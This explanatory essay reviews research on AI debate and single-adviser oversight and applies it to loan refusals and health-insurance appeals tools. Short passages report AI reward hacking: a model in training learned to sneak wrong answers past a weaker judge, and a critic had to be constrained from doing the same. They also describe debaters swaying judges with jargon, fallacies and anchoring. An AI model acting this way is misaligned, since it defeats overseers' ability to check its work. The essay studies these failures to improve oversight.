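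In a debate, the opposing AI quotes the passage about the broken gauge in the first round. The other AI can reply that Mara may be wrong about the tanks, but the judge now knows what the dispute is about. After two more rounds, the judge chooses an answer.

### The first large tests

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. People, many of them from a university debate team, played the experts. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single expert. When GPT-4 played the experts, judges did equally well with both formats.

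Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. The single adviser could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so judges saw similar amounts of text in both formats. Making the AIs more persuasive, for example by choosing the most convincing of several drafts, made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser.

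*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, using only AI judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser across the tasks. But they did clearly better with debate than with no help only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate helped a little or not at all.

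Judges who could read the text themselves did best. If a bank can show an applicant her record in a form she understands, that is probably better than having two AIs quote from it.

Kenton and colleagues call the single adviser a weak baseline because it defends the wrong answer half the time. When they looked only at cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself, it was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges still found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. In any case, a bank's assistant that defends every refusal is wrong whenever the bank should have accepted the applicant.

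### Why asking questions often fails

Khan and colleagues read transcripts of the human judges' mistakes and found that judges with a single adviser most often erred by failing to get the key quotations out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the errors in their single-expert sessions to experts who obscured the relevant evidence. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, letting judges ask questions didn't improve their accuracy, even though it let them pursue their doubts. This may be because an opponent who has read the story already has a strong incentive to raise the most damaging evidence.

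People also have trouble noticing that an adviser is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five science, logic and probability questions with an AI. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted a consistently right adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, which refused applicants rarely get, the wrong adviser persuaded participants 48% of the time and the right one 38%.

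Questioning sometimes works. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people questioned a language model about law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language. In 72 conversations, they reached the right answer even though the model's own guess was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. But overall, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which helped when the model was wrong but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

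### Later experiments with human judges

The judges in the story experiments had no opinion about the story beforehand, but people often already have views about a real dispute. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged.

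Many judges changed their answers, which the average doesn't show. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser defended the wrong one, about half of them (71 of 140) gave up the right answer. Judges switched more often, 75% of the time, when they started with the wrong answer and the adviser defended the right one.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that such aircraft had never existed.

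| Task | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human experts and judges | Not reported | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, AI advisers and human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Stories, AI advisers and AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| COVID-19 claims, human judges | 61% before the adviser, 63% before the debate | 60% | 70% |
| Scientific developments, human judges | 51% before the adviser, 41% before the debate | 49% | 58% |

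The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The debate group improved significantly, but it started below 50%, and its final score of 58% is not much better than guessing. Each of these two groups had fewer than 100 judges, so chance could explain the nine-point difference between their final scores. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, which suggests a panel might do better than one reviewer.

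A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading an AI debate. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. On average, these tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The researchers had kept only the manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary bad rhetoric may have less effect.

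### When AI judges don't benefit

Debate helps AI judges less reliably. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although this could be chance, and the small model Gemma 3's fell from 72% to 48%.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation of when criticism helps a judge. In their study, one AI solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. Criticism helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to take its objections on trust. Five combinations are too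 few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible.

A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A bank could therefore get much of the benefit of a debate by having another AI write one careful objection to each refusal before a person reviews it.

How two advisers interact may matter too. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest AI judges did 6.3% better when the advisers worked through their disagreement together than when they debated. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

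A critic might also protect an AI judge from a party that learns to exploit it, as a bank could after thousands of appeals. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model being trained on mathematics problems learned to get wrong answers past a weaker AI judge. Adding a critic largely prevented this, but the researchers had to constrain the critic to keep it from learning to exploit the judge too.

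### Judges who know something the adviser doesn't

Like the loan applicant who knows which debts are hers, a claimant knows some of the facts firsthand, an advantage the judges in the story experiments lacked. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a drug because the patient hasn't tried a cheaper one first. If she took the cheaper one for three months and it gave her a rash, she knows the stated reason is false.

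Some evidence suggests that private knowledge helps. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people using a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. They concluded that the participants probably did well partly because they knew some answers that the model couldn't supply. They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. That seems right for knowledge of medicine or law, but even a more capable model won't have information about a patient's rash unless somebody provides it.

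Even people who are confident in a correct answer can be persuaded to change it. Among participants who initially judged COVID-19 claims correctly and with strong confidence, 27% switched to the wrong answer after talking to a single adviser, compared with 13% after a debate. However, they were judging public claims rather than their own medical history.

The patient may also not realise that the rash matters. An adviser working for the insurer has no reason to ask about it, whereas one working for her does.

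### AI tools for health insurance appeals

Americans can already use such an adviser when a health insurer refuses to pay. Vollers (2025), in *AI vs. AI*, describes businesses and nonprofits that offer AI tools for disputing refusals and medical bills. The patient typically uploads the refusal letter and her insurance details, and the tool drafts an appeal, which may draw on medical research and earlier successful appeals. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives an example in which a California regulator has overturned an insurer's demand for an X-ray before an MRI scan, and the tool reuses the regulator's wording for another patient.

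These tools could do a lot of good by getting more people to appeal. In 2024, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to America's public insurance for older people, refused 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. According to IntuitionLabs, patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. About 380,000 appeals therefore succeeded, while more than 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. As with content moderation, we can't infer from the success rate how many of the unchallenged refusals were wrong. But if only 20% were, appeals missed almost twice as many mistakes as they corrected.

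Other figures vary widely. Rogin, Mufson and Immell of PBS report that people appealed fewer than 1% of refusals under Affordable Care Act plans in 2023. In a survey of over 4,500 working-age adults with private insurance, which Unell cites, 21% reported a refusal in their family in the past year, and about half of those had appealed. The two figures may cover different kinds of refusals, since people are more likely to remember a refused operation than a small rejected bill. Unell also writes that people find the paperwork intimidating. An AI tool can help with that, but it can't help when providers threaten to send patients' bills to debt collectors during an appeal, as Unell says some have done.

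It is unclear whether the tools also write better appeals. ValuePenguin's *How To Use AI To Take Control of Your Health Insurance* reports that two of them, Claimable and Counterforce Health, advertise success rates of 75% to 80%. That is no better than the 80.7% for Medicare Advantage appeals in general, but much better than the roughly 35% that Unell gives for Affordable Care Act plans, so the comparison depends on which insurance the tools' users have. A fair test would offer a tool to a random half of a group of refused patients, then count how many in each half got their treatment, including those who never appealed.

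### What insurers know and how they respond

Unlike the debaters in the experiments, an appeal tool usually can't see everything the other side has. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. In an insurance dispute, the closest equivalent to the story the debaters quoted from is the claim file, which holds the information the insurer used. ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim* explains that most Americans facing a refusal have a right to request this file, which can include internal messages, case notes and recordings of phone calls. Some patients won after recordings showed that the insurer's staff had introduced errors into their cases, which an appeal tool could not have found from the refusal letter alone.

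There is little evidence on how insurers respond to AI-written appeals. *AI Fights Insurance Denials* (2025) describes a patient called Nixdorf, whose insurer, Premera, approved her drug two days after her appeal and apologised for a nine-month wait. Her letter had also gone to a state governor, an attorney general and several federal agencies, so the approval may have had more to do with who received the letter than with its arguments.

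If AI tools led people to appeal half of Medicare Advantage refusals, insurers would receive about two million appeals a year instead of 470,000. Insurers might respond by refusing fewer requests, which would be the best result for patients. They might also use AI to answer the appeals. Federal guidance requires a qualified clinician to review decisions about whether treatment is medically necessary, but a clinician with thousands of AI-drafted replies to approve may not read them carefully.

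The patient's own tool is also a single adviser. Its task is to argue that she should win, so a persuasive draft isn't good evidence that she has a strong case. She could ask another AI to argue for the insurer before she sends the letter. If it replies that her records don't mention the cheaper drug, she can ask her doctor to add the prescription and the rash.
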